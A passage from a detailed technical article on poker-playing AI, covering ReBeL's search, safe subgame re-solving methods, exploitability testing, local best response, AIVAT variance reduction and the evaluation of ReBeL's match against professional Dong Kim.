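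- **Self-play values.** The value network came from ReBeL's training loop.
- **Self-play values with a policy network.** This added the warm start.
- **Random beliefs.** The value network trained on randomly drawn PBSs.

With self-play, ReBeL reached about the same exploitability as 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game, which is at the lower end of the number of iterations strong poker programs typically run. The network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful.

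The comparison supports self-play over a naive random generator, but it is not a test of DeepStack, because the random-beliefs network had neither card buckets nor DeepStack's more realistic way of generating hands. The experiment shows that, without those two aids, the choice of training positions determines whether the network learns at all. Zarick and colleagues later showed with Supremus that networks in DeepStack's style can support very strong play.

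Turn endgame hold'em is also easier than full HUNL in that it has only two betting rounds, so the network has to learn values for two kinds of position, the end of the turn and the start of the river, instead of six. The exploitability measured in this smaller game therefore doesn't carry over to the full game.

### Comparison with AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, also learns from scratch by combining search with self-play. Its network estimates the value of a position and suggests moves, its search improves on those suggestions, and the network then trains on the improved play.

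If nothing is hidden, ReBeL's procedure comes close to this. Each player has only one possible infostate in any public state, so the beliefs are always certain and the PBS is just the position on the board. The value network returns one number per player, which doesn't depend on how the players reached the position, so the leaf values stay the same on every iteration. There is also no range of beliefs to cover.

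The main remaining difference is that AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which extends the most promising lines further, while ReBeL runs CFR on a subgame of fixed size. AlphaZero also trains its value estimates on the final results of its games, whereas ReBeL trains on the values its searches compute. Every AlphaZero search uses the move probabilities from its network, but ReBeL can search without its policy network.

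AlphaZero could in principle play the referee's version of a card game. Meta AI's *ReBeL* (2020), a summary for general readers, calls this incredibly inefficient, because every move would be a long list of probabilities. The ReBeL algorithm avoids the problem by using CFR to move toward higher values of the value function.

ReBeL and AlphaZero both need the exact rules of the game. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, learns a model of the rules instead, and Meta AI called a similar extension of ReBeL a valuable next step. LAMIR, which learns a model of the game, has since partly achieved this.

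After training, AlphaZero can use the same search against any opponent because the current position is visible on the board. ReBeL's position includes beliefs about both players' hands, which depend on both players' strategies. ReBeL can compute these beliefs exactly in self-play because it controls both strategies, but against any other opponent it has access only to its own.

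## Playing against an opponent whose strategy is unknown

In a real match, the program does not know the opponent's strategy, but its search still has to start from a public belief state (PBS). The program therefore needs an assumption about how the opponent has played so far.

### Unsafe search

*Unsafe search* assumes that the opponent has played the way the program would have. The program solves the earlier part of the game, takes the opponent's strategy from that solution, and uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each hand the opponent might hold. It then uses those probabilities to compute an equilibrium for the rest of the game.

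Brown and colleagues show how it fails in the modified Rock-Paper-Scissors game, where Scissors doubles the stakes. Suppose player 2 runs CFR on player 1's move and gets (0.4001, 0.3999, 0.2), which is almost exactly the equilibrium. Player 2's average winnings against that strategy are:

- Rock: 2 × 0.2 − 0.3999 = +0.0001
- Paper: 0.4001 − 2 × 0.2 = +0.0001
- Scissors: 2 × 0.3999 − 2 × 0.4001 = −0.0004

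Rock and Paper have equal value in the search, so it may return either of them or any mixture of the two. Brown and colleagues consider the case where it returns pure Paper. An opponent who knows this can play Scissors and win 2 points every game. Pure Rock would lose 1 point a game to an opponent who plays Paper.

More accurate beliefs would not help, because all three replies earn zero against exactly (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), so nothing in the search favors the equilibrium mixture. Player 2 needs that mixture only because player 1 could switch to another strategy, and unsafe search treats player 1's strategy as fixed.

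### The resolving game

Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013) gave the first method with a guarantee in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*. It was part of CFR-D, which they designed to save memory by keeping a strategy only for the early part of the game, discarding the rest, and recomputing it when play gets there. They estimated that limit hold'em would need less than 16 GB of memory with CFR-D, although the computation would take too long.

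To recompute a subgame safely, the program needs two things from its earlier solution. One is its own *range*, the probability that its own choices would have led to the subgame with each of its hands. The other is a list with one value per opposing infostate, giving the most the opponent could win from there against the program's old strategy. The program then builds a modified subgame, called a *resolving game*:

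1. Chance picks a starting situation. Its probability depends on the deal and the program's own range, and leaves out the opponent's earlier choices.
2. The opponent sees their own infostate and chooses between two options. *Terminate* ends the game and pays the listed value. *Follow* enters the subgame, which continues under the normal rules.
3. CFR solves this game.
4. The program plays its side of the solution and discards the opponent's side.

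In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the listed value is zero for each of player 1's three choices. If player 2 always played Paper, player 1 would follow with Scissors, winning 2, and terminate with Rock. Player 2 therefore has to keep player 1's expected payoff from each choice at zero or less, which is possible only by playing Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

The opponent can always terminate, so the resolving game is worth at least the listed values to them. The program can always repeat its old strategy, so the game is worth no more than that either. In the solution, the opponent therefore never earns more than the listed values by following. Burch and colleagues proved that the opponent's best result in the whole game then does not improve either, because their earlier moves only determine which infostate they arrive in, and none of these infostates has become more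 valuable. This argument requires that there be only two players. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, proved the first guarantee for more than two players, which holds only under certain conditions.

If the solutions are only approximate, exploitability can rise by at most

$$(N-1)\,\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_R$$

where N is the number of infostates at the start of the subgame, ε_S is the error of the original strategy and ε_R the error in solving the resolving game. Poker players can hold over a thousand different hands, so this bound is loose there.

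Burch and colleagues tested the method on Leduc poker. They computed a nearly exact equilibrium, deleted the strategy for the second betting round, and recomputed it during play. Exploitability fell towards zero at the usual 1/√T rate with their method, but levelled off at about 0.08 chips per hand with an unsafe method. The two methods took almost the same time.

Another experiment tried to improve a poor strategy, which merged some cards and lost 0.382 chips per hand to a perfect opponent. Resolving reduced this loss to between 0.23 and 0.29 after 2,000 iterations, while unsafe search left it at 0.39. Unsafe search won about 0.004 chips per hand more than resolving when it played directly against the old strategy, because its assumption about the opponent was correct in that match.

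### Maximum margins and gifts

Resolving guarantees only that the new strategy is no worse than the old one. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* explains how to aim for an improvement, using a game called Coin Toss. A coin lands Heads or Tails, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 can sell the coin, which is worth +0.5 on average if it shows Heads and −0.5 if it shows Tails. If player 1 plays on instead, player 2 guesses the side. Player 1 loses a dollar if the guess is correct and wins a dollar if it is wrong. Player 2 can also forfeit, which gives player 1 a dollar and is always a mistake.

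Player 2's best strategy is to guess Heads a quarter of the time and Tails three quarters. Player 1 then earns 0.5 by playing on with Heads and −0.5 with Tails, the same as by selling. If the two selling prices were swapped, the best guessing probabilities would swap too. Player 2's best strategy after player 1 plays on therefore depends on what player 1 could have earned by selling, in a part of the game that was never reached.

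Suppose that in a poor blueprint, player 2 guesses Heads half the time, guesses Tails a quarter of the time, and forfeits otherwise, while player 1 plays on 3/4 of the time with Heads and 1/2 of the time with Tails. Unsafe search computes a 60% chance that the coin shows Heads when player 1 plays on, so it always guesses Heads. Player 1 can then sell the coin whenever it shows Heads and play on whenever it shows Tails.

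If player 1 plays on, the blueprint limits their expected payoff to 0 with Heads and 0.5 with Tails, so a resolving game uses these as its listed values. Any strategy that guesses Heads at least half the time and Tails at least a quarter of the time solves the resolving game. This includes the blueprint, even though its forfeits gain nothing.

*Maximum-margin solving* removes this slack. The *margin* at an opposing infostate is the listed value minus what the opponent can get against the new strategy. Resolving only requires every margin to be zero or more, while maximum-margin solving makes the smallest margin as large as possible. In Coin Toss, it guesses Heads with probability 5/8 and Tails with 3/8, which gives a margin of 1/4 at both infostates. To find such a strategy with CFR, the program subtracts each listed value from the payoffs and lets the opponent choose the starting infostate.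 The opponent picks the infostate with the smallest margin, so the program has to increase that margin. *Game of Thought* (2026), which applies game theory to how language models seek information, uses this method and reports better results than unsafe search in preliminary tests.

*Reach solving* also accounts for *gifts*, the amounts player 1 gives up by making mistakes. Under the blueprint, player 1 earns 0 by playing on with Heads but could have sold for 0.5, so playing on is a gift of 0.5. Player 2 can let that infostate's value to player 1 rise by up to 0.5 without giving player 1 a reason to play on. Raising the listed value for Heads from 0 to 0.5 lets player 2 defend better against Tails.

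The last column shows what a perfect player 1 would win on average against each strategy.

| Method | Player 2 guesses Heads | Player 2 guesses Tails | Player 1's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Unsafe search | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Resolving | at least 0.5 | at least 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Maximum margin | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Reach with maximum margin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
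| Equilibrium | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

The program must not count the same gift twice. If the coin toss led to two equally likely subgames, player 2 could allow Heads to earn 1 in one of them or 0.5 in both, but not 1 in both. A gift may also turn out not to exist. If the program also searched after a sale, and that search lowered the selling price for Heads to 0.25, a gift of 0.5 would be too large. The safe version therefore counts only what the opponent could have earned from moves that end the game immediately.

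### Replacing guarantees with estimates

Brown and Sandholm measured the exploitability of these methods in small versions of hold'em. The blueprint grouped hands into buckets, but the search did not. The table gives the results in mbb per hand.

| Method | Flop hold'em, 200 buckets | Flop hold'em, 30,000 buckets | Turn hold'em, 20,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
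| Unsafe search | 65.6 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Resolving | 179.6 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Maximum margin | 134.7 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Reach with maximum margin | 134.0 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| Reach with estimated values | 49.3 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Unsafe search did far better than the safe methods in two of these columns, but made the strategy almost ten times more exploitable in the other. The safe methods always improved on the blueprint, but often only modestly, because a poor blueprint results in high listed values for the opponent.

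The last row replaces those values with an estimate of what the opponent would earn if both sides played well. A rough strategy can supply good estimates. In flop hold'em, a simplified game 0.02% of the full size produced strategies that lost 112 and 21 mbb per hand to perfect opponents, but its estimate of the game's value was 35 mbb, close to the true value of 37. However, the resulting strategy may be more exploitable than the blueprint. For maximum-margin solving in games without private actions, Brown and Sandholm proved that exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest that changes inside the subgames could achieve, where Δ is the largest error in the estimates.

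The method in the last row also treats the listed values as uncertain. Suppose the estimates for two opposing infostates are 1 and 10. One strategy limits the opponent to 0.99 and 9.99, and another to 1.01 and 0. The ordinary methods select the first because the second exceeds a limit by 0.01. If the estimates could be off by more than 0.01, the second is clearly better. Drawing the listed values at random around the estimates leads the search to select the second strategy.

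### Bets outside the program's list

The same methods handle bets the program had not considered. *Nested solving* builds a new subgame whenever the opponent makes such a bet. Brown and Sandholm describe two versions. The first, which takes less computation, starts the subgame immediately after the bet and lists, for each opposing hand, what the opponent could have won with the bets already in the program's strategy. The opponent should then gain nothing by choosing the unusual size. The second starts the subgame at the decision where the opponent bet and adds the new size to the options. Unsafe search needs the second version because the old strategy gives the new bet zero probability, so Bayes' rule cannot produce beliefs from it.

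In a flop hold'em test, the program's strategy included bets of half the pot and the whole pot, but the opponent could also bet three quarters of the pot. When the program treated that bet as one of its two sizes, it was exploitable for 1,465 mbb per hand. Nested solving reduced this to 150 with the resolving game, 148 with unsafe search, 122 with maximum margins, and 119 with maximum margins combined with reach solving.

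Libratus used nested solving from the third betting round onwards, re-solving after every later bet by the opponent. Its subgames ran to the end of the hand, which made them too large to solve in the earlier rounds. Brown, Sandholm and Amos later pointed out that depth-limited search makes nested solving practical early in the game too.

ReBeL adds the unfamiliar bet to the subgame it is solving, which is closer to the version that takes more computation. Its convergence theorem does not cover this step, because the search that chose ReBeL's earlier moves did not include the bet.

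### DeepStack's continual re-solving

DeepStack applies the resolving game at every decision and never stores a strategy for the whole game. *Student of Games* (2021), which describes a later algorithm for games with and without hidden information, calls this *continual re-solving* and likens it to classical game search. Throughout a hand, DeepStack keeps only the two lists that a resolving game needs, its own range and the opponent's values. It updates them as follows:

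- **When DeepStack acts**, it solves a depth-limited resolving game from the two lists and draws an action from the strategy for its actual hand. It updates its own range with Bayes' rule and replaces the opponent's values with those the search computed for the chosen action.
- **When new shared cards appear**, it takes the opponent's values for those cards from the last search and removes hands that are no longer possible from its own range.
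- **When the opponent acts**, it changes nothing.

DeepStack can skip the last update because the listed values already limit what the opponent can gain from any bet. It doesn't need the opponent's range either, since the choice between Follow and Terminate shows which hands are worth bringing into the subgame.

CFR needs many iterations to work out that choice, so DeepStack uses a shortcut for its first decision in each betting round. It estimates the opponent's range from its previous search and gives the estimate a weight of 0.9. If the opponent has already acted in the round, the estimate only changes how often the resolving game deals each hand, and the guarantee still holds. If DeepStack acts first, the game forces the opponent to follow 90% of the time with a hand drawn from the estimate, so the guarantee fails if the estimate is wrong.

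DeepStack also leaves early iterations out of its average strategy. It averages the last 20 of 1,000 iterations before the flop, the last 500 of 1,000 on the flop and turn, and the last 1,000 of 2,000 on the river.

### Choosing among the solutions

DeepStack uses the resolving game because it did better than maximum margins in early tests. That was puzzling, since maximum margins have the stronger guarantee. The usual explanation was that DeepStack's values are only estimates, which can make the limits impossible to satisfy. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, January 2026) shows that maximum margins can do worse even with exact values.

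In one example, player 2 secretly chooses Heads or Tails. Player 1 scores 1 for matching the choice, 0 for missing, and −1 for forfeiting. In equilibrium, player 1 chooses each side half the time and earns an average of 0.5. Player 1's blueprint forfeits half the time and chooses Heads otherwise, so it earns 0 against Heads and −0.5 against Tails. Maximum-margin solving raises both values by the largest equal amount, which means choosing Heads three quarters of the time. The new strategy earns 0.75 against Heads but only 0.25 against Tails, because it keeps the blueprint's imbalance between the two.

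The equilibrium is a solution of the resolving game, but so is the blueprint. If player 2 prefers to terminate, play never enters the subgame, so player 1 loses nothing in the resolving game by forfeiting in the subgame, but in the real game player 2 cannot terminate.

Kubíček and colleagues therefore require the opponent to choose every option at the entrance with at least a small probability, and let that probability shrink towards zero. Forfeiting now lowers the expected payoff, so no solution includes it. They call the result a *gadget game sequential equilibrium*, after the term *gadget games* for resolving and maximum-margin games. They prove that for every ordinary solution, some refined solution is at least as good against every opposing infostate at the start of the subgame.

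The small probabilities can differ between infostates. Kubíček and colleagues set them in proportion to how often the opponent's blueprint would reach each infostate. Unsafe search relies on the same information, but here it only helps choose among safe solutions. In CFR, this means mixing a little of this distribution into the opponent's strategy at the entrance. Each iteration takes about as much computation as before, but the search may need more iterations.

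The experiments used five-card Goofspiel, Leduc poker and a small Liar's Dice, with 25 blueprints from different stages of CFR and 20 random ones in each game. The refinement never increased exploitability and sometimes cut it by more than half, with larger gains in the resolving game. Maximum margins often did better than resolving without the refinement, as earlier work had found, but resolving did better in Leduc poker once the refinement was added. Unsafe search did well when the blueprint was poor and got worse as the blueprint improved. Refined resolving came close to unsafe search while staying safe.

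The results for depth-limited search were more mixed. The researchers trained ten value functions each for seven-card Goofspiel and a larger version of Liar's Dice, played the methods against each other, and recorded each method's win rate against its worst opponent. In Goofspiel, unsafe search did well and maximum margins did poorly, with or without the refinement. In Liar's Dice, these results were reversed. Refined resolving with the blueprint's probabilities did well in both games.

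The worst result against a handful of opponents is only a rough substitute for exploitability. Kubíček and colleagues also show that in some games, neither gadget game's solutions include the best possible continuation. They leave tests on Texas hold'em to future work.

### ReBeL's alternative: play one random iteration

All of these methods add constraints to the search. Brown and colleagues argue that the constraints complicate the search and hurt performance. They note that every earlier search-based poker program used unsafe search at least part of the time. They also argue that, for a program trained by self-play, a resolving game can lead to beliefs that never came up in training, where the value network may be inaccurate.

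ReBeL instead runs the training procedure again during the match, without the random exploratory moves. In each subgame, it plays its own strategy from a randomly drawn iteration and assumes that the opponent plays the opponent's strategy from the same iteration. The next search starts from the beliefs that follow from this assumption.

The assumption about the opponent is usually wrong, but the method is safe anyway, as the Rock-Paper-Scissors game shows. When CFR-D searched player 1's move, player 2's best replies on the first three iterations were Rock, Scissors and Paper. On the next two iterations, player 1's strategies were (0.47, 0.19, 0.33) and (0.51, 0.38, 0.11), and the best replies were Rock and Paper. If player 2 picks one of the five iterations at random and plays the best reply from it, player 2 plays Rock with probability 2/5, Paper with 2/5 and Scissors with 1/5. This is exactly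 the equilibrium strategy, although each reply is a pure action that an opponent could beat.

The match is exact only because the example stops after five iterations. In general, player 2's reply on each iteration holds player 1's current strategy to zero or less. CFR keeps player 1's regret low, so no fixed choice would have done much better against the same series of replies. Player 1 therefore cannot win much against a random draw from that series. This holds however the real player 1 behaves, provided that player 1 does not know which iteration player 2 has drawn.

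### What Theorem 3 proves

ReBeL's Theorem 3 extends this argument to whole games. It assumes a value network whose error is at most δ at every leaf PBS, and the proof works backwards from the end of the game.

The last subgame has no leaves, so the average strategy from T iterations of CFR is within k₁/√T of equilibrium. Picking one iteration at random and following its strategy is equivalent to playing that average, so it has the same guarantee.

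One step earlier, suppose that the program's play beyond each leaf is within δ of equilibrium, whichever iteration led there. The theorem for CFR-D then puts the average strategy within

$$k_2\,\delta+\frac{k_3}{\sqrt{T}}$$

of equilibrium, and the program can again draw one iteration instead of averaging. Repeating the step back to the opening gives a bound for the whole game of C₁δ + C₂/√T. The constants depend on the game and include the build-up of errors from one cut to the next.

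The printed theorem instead gives δC₁ + δC₂/√T, where the network error δ multiplies both terms. With a perfect network, this would make the play an exact equilibrium after one iteration of CFR, when the strategy is still uniform. The printed form also contradicts the first step of the proof, where the 1/√T error appears without any network. The proof supports a bound in which δ multiplies only the first term, the same form as DeepStack's bound.

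The theorem holds regardless of how the network was trained, and Brown and colleagues note that DeepStack could therefore play this way too. Like Theorem 2, this theorem does not cover the modified form of CFR-AVG that ReBeL uses in poker. ReBeL's poker results also do not isolate the effect of random-iteration play, because they come from tests of complete programs.

Playing a single iteration's strategy instead of the average also risks drawing one of the first, very crude strategies. With 1,024 equally likely iterations, about 1% of searches would play one of the first ten. The weighted draw that ReBeL already uses in training makes this about a hundred times rarer.

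### Soundness over many games

Exploitability is defined for a fixed strategy, but a program that searches during play may use a different strategy each time it reaches the same situation. Šustr, Schmid and colleagues (2020) argue in *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* that such programs need a separate standard. They call an algorithm *(k, ε)-sound* if, over k or more games against any opponent, its average result is at least as good as that of a fixed strategy within ε of equilibrium.

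Their example is a version of Matching Pennies. Player 1 secretly chooses Heads or Tails, and a public random event then sends player 2 to one of two rooms. Player 1 wins a point if player 2 makes the same choice and loses one otherwise. Player 2's strategy is an equilibrium strategy if the probabilities of choosing Heads in the two rooms average one half. For example, player 2 can always choose Heads in one room and Tails in the other.

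The algorithm *PlayCache* plays Heads in the first room it enters and Tails in the other, and remembers both choices. A researcher who asks for its choice in each room gets Heads for one and Tails for the other, which is unexploitable. But the algorithm's first move in a match is always Heads, so player 1 can always win the first game by choosing Heads. After that, the algorithm breaks even on average. Asking for its choice in one room changes its choice in the other, so no fixed strategy describes how it plays.

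Until then, researchers had commonly evaluated search programs in this way, by querying every infostate and measuring how exploitable the combined answers were. Šustr and colleagues found that one published algorithm, Online Outcome Sampling, had a weaker guarantee than its designers had claimed. Each of its answers is consistent with some equilibrium, but different answers may belong to different equilibria. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that combining such answers is good enough in games without hidden information, provided the equilibria are also optimal in positions that play would not normally reach. With hidden information, the combined strategy can be highly exploitable. Šustr and colleagues confirmed the weakness in two small games.

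ReBeL avoids PlayCache's problem if it picks new iterations at random in every hand. Earlier hands then don't affect the current one, and a single average strategy describes its play. To save time, the poker program stores the preflop subgames it has solved and reuses them. This is harmless as long as it stores all the iterations and picks again at random each time. If it reused the same pick, an opponent could learn over many hands which iteration it was playing and exploit that iteration's strategy.

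## Testing how strong the resulting strategy is

The error bounds in Theorems 2 and 3 contain constants that nobody has worked out for poker, so a trained program's strength has to be measured. The most informative test computes exactly how much a perfect opponent would win against it, but this works only in small games. For larger games, researchers let a simple opponent search for weaknesses, or play the program against other programs and people.

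### Exact exploitability in Liar's Dice

Measuring exploitability exactly requires the program's strategy at every infostate. A computer then works backwards from the end of the game to find the best response. *BluffJAX*, a software library of card and bluffing games, does this for Kuhn poker and Leduc poker. Uniformly random play has an exploitability of 0.458 chips per hand in Kuhn poker and 2.374 in Leduc poker. Both figures match earlier published values, so they are useful for checking new implementations.

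Brown and colleagues tested ReBeL in four small versions of Liar's Dice. Each search looked two actions ahead and ran 1,024 iterations, the same number as the whole-game baselines. The ReBeL figures are averages over the last three saved versions of the network.

| Algorithm | One 4-sided die each | One 5-sided die each | One 6-sided die each | Two 3-sided dice each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play on the whole game | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.039 | 0.057 |
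| CFR on the whole game | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ReBeL with fictitious play | 0.041 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| ReBeL with CFR-D | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.017 |

If a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, an exploitability of 0.024 means that a perfect opponent would win 51.2% of the games. That is a small weakness, but roughly ten times that of CFR on the whole game. ReBeL's advantage is that it can run on games too large for whole-game CFR. These four games are all small enough for whole-game CFR, since the largest has fewer than 40,000 infostates.

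With fictitious play, ReBeL beat the whole-game run in two of the four versions, probably because fictitious play converges slowly and ReBeL gives every subgame its own 1,024 iterations.

ReBeL's exploitability figures are upper bounds because nobody can compute its exact strategy. It draws a random iteration in every subgame, so its true strategy averages over an enormous number of combinations of draws. The researchers ran the procedure 1,024 times with fresh draws, averaged the resulting strategies, and measured the average's exploitability. A best response to this sample can exploit chance features of those particular draws, which a real opponent could not foresee.

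In Matching Pennies, a player who flips a fair coin before every game cannot be exploited. If a researcher estimates this player's strategy from a single draw, the estimate is always Heads or always Tails, and a best response wins 1 point per game against it. With two draws, the best response wins 0.5 on average, because the draws agree half the time. With 1,024 draws it still wins about 0.025, although the true exploitability is zero. ReBeL's individual strategies are less extreme than always playing Heads or always playing Tails, so the overestimate is presumably smaller there, but Brown and colleagues did not separate it from real errors.

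Turn endgame hold'em, where ReBeL matched about 125 iterations of whole-game CFR, is also small enough for exact measurement, but full HUNL is not.

### Local best response

The simple opponent that Lisý and Bowling used against earlier poker programs is the usual substitute in HUNL. Its name is *local best response* (LBR). It has access to the program's strategy and uses it in three steps:

1. After each of the program's actions, it updates the probability of every hand the program might hold with Bayes' rule.
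2. For each bet it could make, it works out how often the program would fold, and how often its own hand would beat the hands that don't fold.
3. It picks the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming that nobody bets again afterwards.

Suppose the pot holds $1,000 and LBR can check or bet $1,000. The program would fold 60% of its hands to the bet. LBR's hand beats 10% of the hands that call and 40% of those that fold, which is 28% of them all. Checking is therefore worth 0.28 × $1,000 = $280. Betting wins the pot immediately 60% of the time. Otherwise LBR wins $2,000 one time in ten and loses $1,000 nine times in ten:

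$$0.6\times 1000+0.4\times(0.1\times 2000-0.9\times 1000)=320$$

So LBR bluffs, but a perfect opponent would also plan for later bets and might win more. LBR's winnings are therefore a lower bound on how much a perfect opponent could win.

ReBeL beat LBR by 881 ± 94 mbb per hand, where ± means one standard error. DeepStack had beaten it by 383 ± 112 under the same settings. LBR had to call throughout the first two betting rounds, and in the last two it could fold, call, bet the pot or bet all its chips. Earlier programs lost thousands of mbb per hand to an LBR with those four actions, so ReBeL avoids their worst weaknesses.

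The size of the win means much less. When LBR loses, its lower bound on exploitability is negative, which is uninformative because exploitability can never be negative. An opponent who always folds loses only 750 mbb per hand, so a loss of 881 mostly reflects how poorly this version of LBR played. It is not evidence that ReBeL is closer to equilibrium than DeepStack. An LBR with more bet sizes, or one that could bet in the early rounds, might have found a way to exploit ReBeL.

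### Matches against other programs

The results against Slumbot and Baby Tartanian8 are in mbb per hand, with standard errors. Modicum's margins of error look smaller here than in its original paper because that paper reported 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide.

| Program | Against Slumbot | Against Baby Tartanian8 |
|---|---|---|
| ReBeL | 45 ± 5 | 9 ± 4 |
| ReBeL trained with CFR-D | 39 ± 6 | −10 ± 3 |
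| Modicum | 11 ± 5 | 6 ± 3 |
| Libratus | not reported | 63 ± 14 |

ReBeL's winning margin over Slumbot is nine standard errors above zero, but its margin over Baby Tartanian8 is only a little more than two. Libratus's margin over Baby Tartanian8 was seven times ReBeL's, a difference of 54 mbb with a standard error of about 15.

This doesn't make Libratus the stronger program, because the margin depends on which mistakes the opponent makes. For example, switching ReBeL from CFR-D to CFR-AVG gained 19 mbb against Baby Tartanian8 but only 6 against Slumbot.

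Head-to-head results can also form a cycle, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors. A program can beat every opponent it is tested against and still have a large weakness that none of them exploits.

### Matches against people and AIVAT

People play slowly, and luck greatly affects the result of a single hand. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. Claudico lost by more than 90 mbb per hand, a margin professionals consider huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

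Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, introduced a way to remove much of the luck from the score. The name stands for action-informed value assessment tool. It starts from a rough estimate u of what each position is worth to the program. Whenever the dealer or the program makes a random choice, AIVAT compares the average estimate before the choice with the estimate for what actually happened, and adds the difference to the score:

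$$\text{corrected result}=\text{result}+\sum_{\text{choices}}\Big(\sum_a p(a)\,u(a)-u(a^{*})\Big)$$

Here p(a) is the probability of outcome a, and a* is the outcome that occurred. For example, suppose the last shared card has a one in four chance of helping the program. If it helps, the program wins $800, and otherwise the program breaks even.

| | Good card (1/4) | Other card (3/4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
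| Actual result | +800 | 0 | +200 |
| Correction, using exact estimates (800 and 0) | −600 | +200 | 0 |
| Corrected result | +200 | +200 | +200 |
| Correction, using rough estimates (400 and 0) | −300 | +100 | 0 |
| Corrected result | +500 | +100 | +200 |

Exact estimates remove all of the luck, while badly wrong ones leave half of the spread but still give the correct average. The correction averages zero whatever the estimates are, provided that the probabilities are right, so AIVAT is *unbiased* and a player can't improve their expected score by adapting to the method.

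The human cannot see the program's cards, so they would have acted the same way if the program had held another hand and made the same bets. AIVAT therefore also replaces the actual result with an average over all the hands the program could have held, weighted by how likely the program was to play each hand that way. AIVAT does not correct for the human's own choices, because their probabilities are unknown.

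Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million hands of HUNL between two programs, using value estimates from a very crude version of the game. Correcting only for the cards cut the standard deviation by 18%. The full method cut it by 68%, so one corrected hand gives about as much precision as ten uncorrected hands. Better value estimates reduce the variance further. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models at HUNL against the strong program GTO Wizard, reports a thirtyfold reduction in variance, so its 5,000-hand matches are as precise as about 150,000 uncorrected hands.

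AIVAT can reverse the sign of a result. In one experiment with five humans at the table, Pluribus lost chips overall, but its corrected score showed it was the better player.

The freedom to choose any value estimates also makes it possible to produce false results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Juho Kim and Sandholm (2026) fitted the estimates to the 10,000 hands already played in that Pluribus experiment. When they chose the estimates that minimized variance, all fourteen participants appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. They could also make any participant appear to be a significant winner or a significant loser. The proof that AIVAT is unbiased assumes that the estimates don't depend on the hands being tested, so researchers have to fix them beforehand.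 Kim and Sandholm stress that the original Pluribus result was correct.

They also proposed giving less weight to hands where the estimates are uncertain. This cut the number of hands needed by up to 43%, but it can introduce bias.

### The match against Dong Kim

ReBeL's human opponent was Dong Kim, a specialist in two-player poker who had lost less to Libratus than the three other professionals who faced it. He played 7,500 hands from home, at his own pace, on up to four tables at once. ReBeL won by 165 ± 69 mbb per hand with AIVAT and by 358 ± 188 without it.

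The uncorrected result is 1.9 standard errors from zero, which would not show that ReBeL was better by the usual standard. The corrected result is 2.4 standard errors from zero. If ReBeL and its opponent had been equally strong, luck would produce a gap this large in either direction about 1.7% of the time. The 95% interval runs from 30 to 300 mbb, which is from a modest advantage to an overwhelming one. AIVAT reduced the standard error by a factor of 2.7, so the 7,500 hands gave as precise an estimate as about 56,000 hands would have given without it.

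The standard error covers only randomness in the cards and in the players' choices, not differences between people, and Kim was the only person tested. His earlier results also don't establish that he was the strongest of the four players in the Libratus match, because Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the match was too noisy to rank them.

Kim's pay may also have affected the result. He earned $1 per hand, plus or minus $0.05 for every big blind he won or lost per hundred hands, with a minimum of $0.75. A loss of 50 mbb per hand brought his pay down to the minimum, so reducing a loss from 165 mbb to 100 would not have raised it, although Kim didn't know his exact score during the match.

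ReBeL's 165 is 18 higher than the 147 ± 39 that Libratus won against its four opponents combined, but that difference has a standard error of 79, so it doesn't show which program is stronger. Libratus won only 29 ± 78 against Kim alone. ReBeL won 136 more against him, but the standard error of that difference is 104, so luck could easily explain it too.

The conditions differed too. Libratus played 120,000 hands over twenty days against opponents competing for a share of $200,000. The evidence supports the claim that ReBeL beat one leading professional, but it isn't enough to rank ReBeL against Libratus.

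### Stopping a match early

Standard errors like Kim's assume that the researchers fix the number of hands in advance. Anyone who checks the score after every hand and stops at the first significant result will often find a difference that doesn't exist. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) simulated 2,000 matches between equally strong players. Checking an ordinary 95% interval from hand 30 onwards produced a false winner in 61% of them, typically after about 59 hands.

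Their method combines AIVAT with *confidence sequences*, intervals wide enough to remain valid at every moment of the match, so the researchers can stop whenever they like. The value estimates can also improve during the match, as long as the estimates for each hand depend only on earlier hands. This avoids the problem Kim and Sandholm warned about, since no hand influences its own correction.

Li and colleagues applied two kinds of confidence sequence to 71,439 hands that 15 language-model players had played against GTO Wizard. They counted the hands needed to know the win rate to within one big blind:

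- **The approximate kind**, which becomes accurate as the number of hands grows, needed 74 times fewer hands with AIVAT than without it.
- **The exact kind** needed only 1.37 times fewer.

The exact kind needs a limit B on how much a single hand can count, and its margin of error after t hands is never smaller than

$$\frac{4B\ln(2/\alpha)}{t}$$

where α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. In HUNL with stacks of 200 big blinds, B is at least 200. Even with no luck left at all, the interval needs about 2,950 hands to reach one big blind. One big blind is 1,000 mbb, far too coarse for most questions about poker programs. Matching the precision of the Kim result, about ±135 mbb, would take roughly 22,000 hands, three times as many as Kim played. Li and colleagues also have no proof that a corrected hand can never count for more than 200 big blinds, so their exact HUNL figure is only illustrative. They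 did prove such a limit for Leduc poker.

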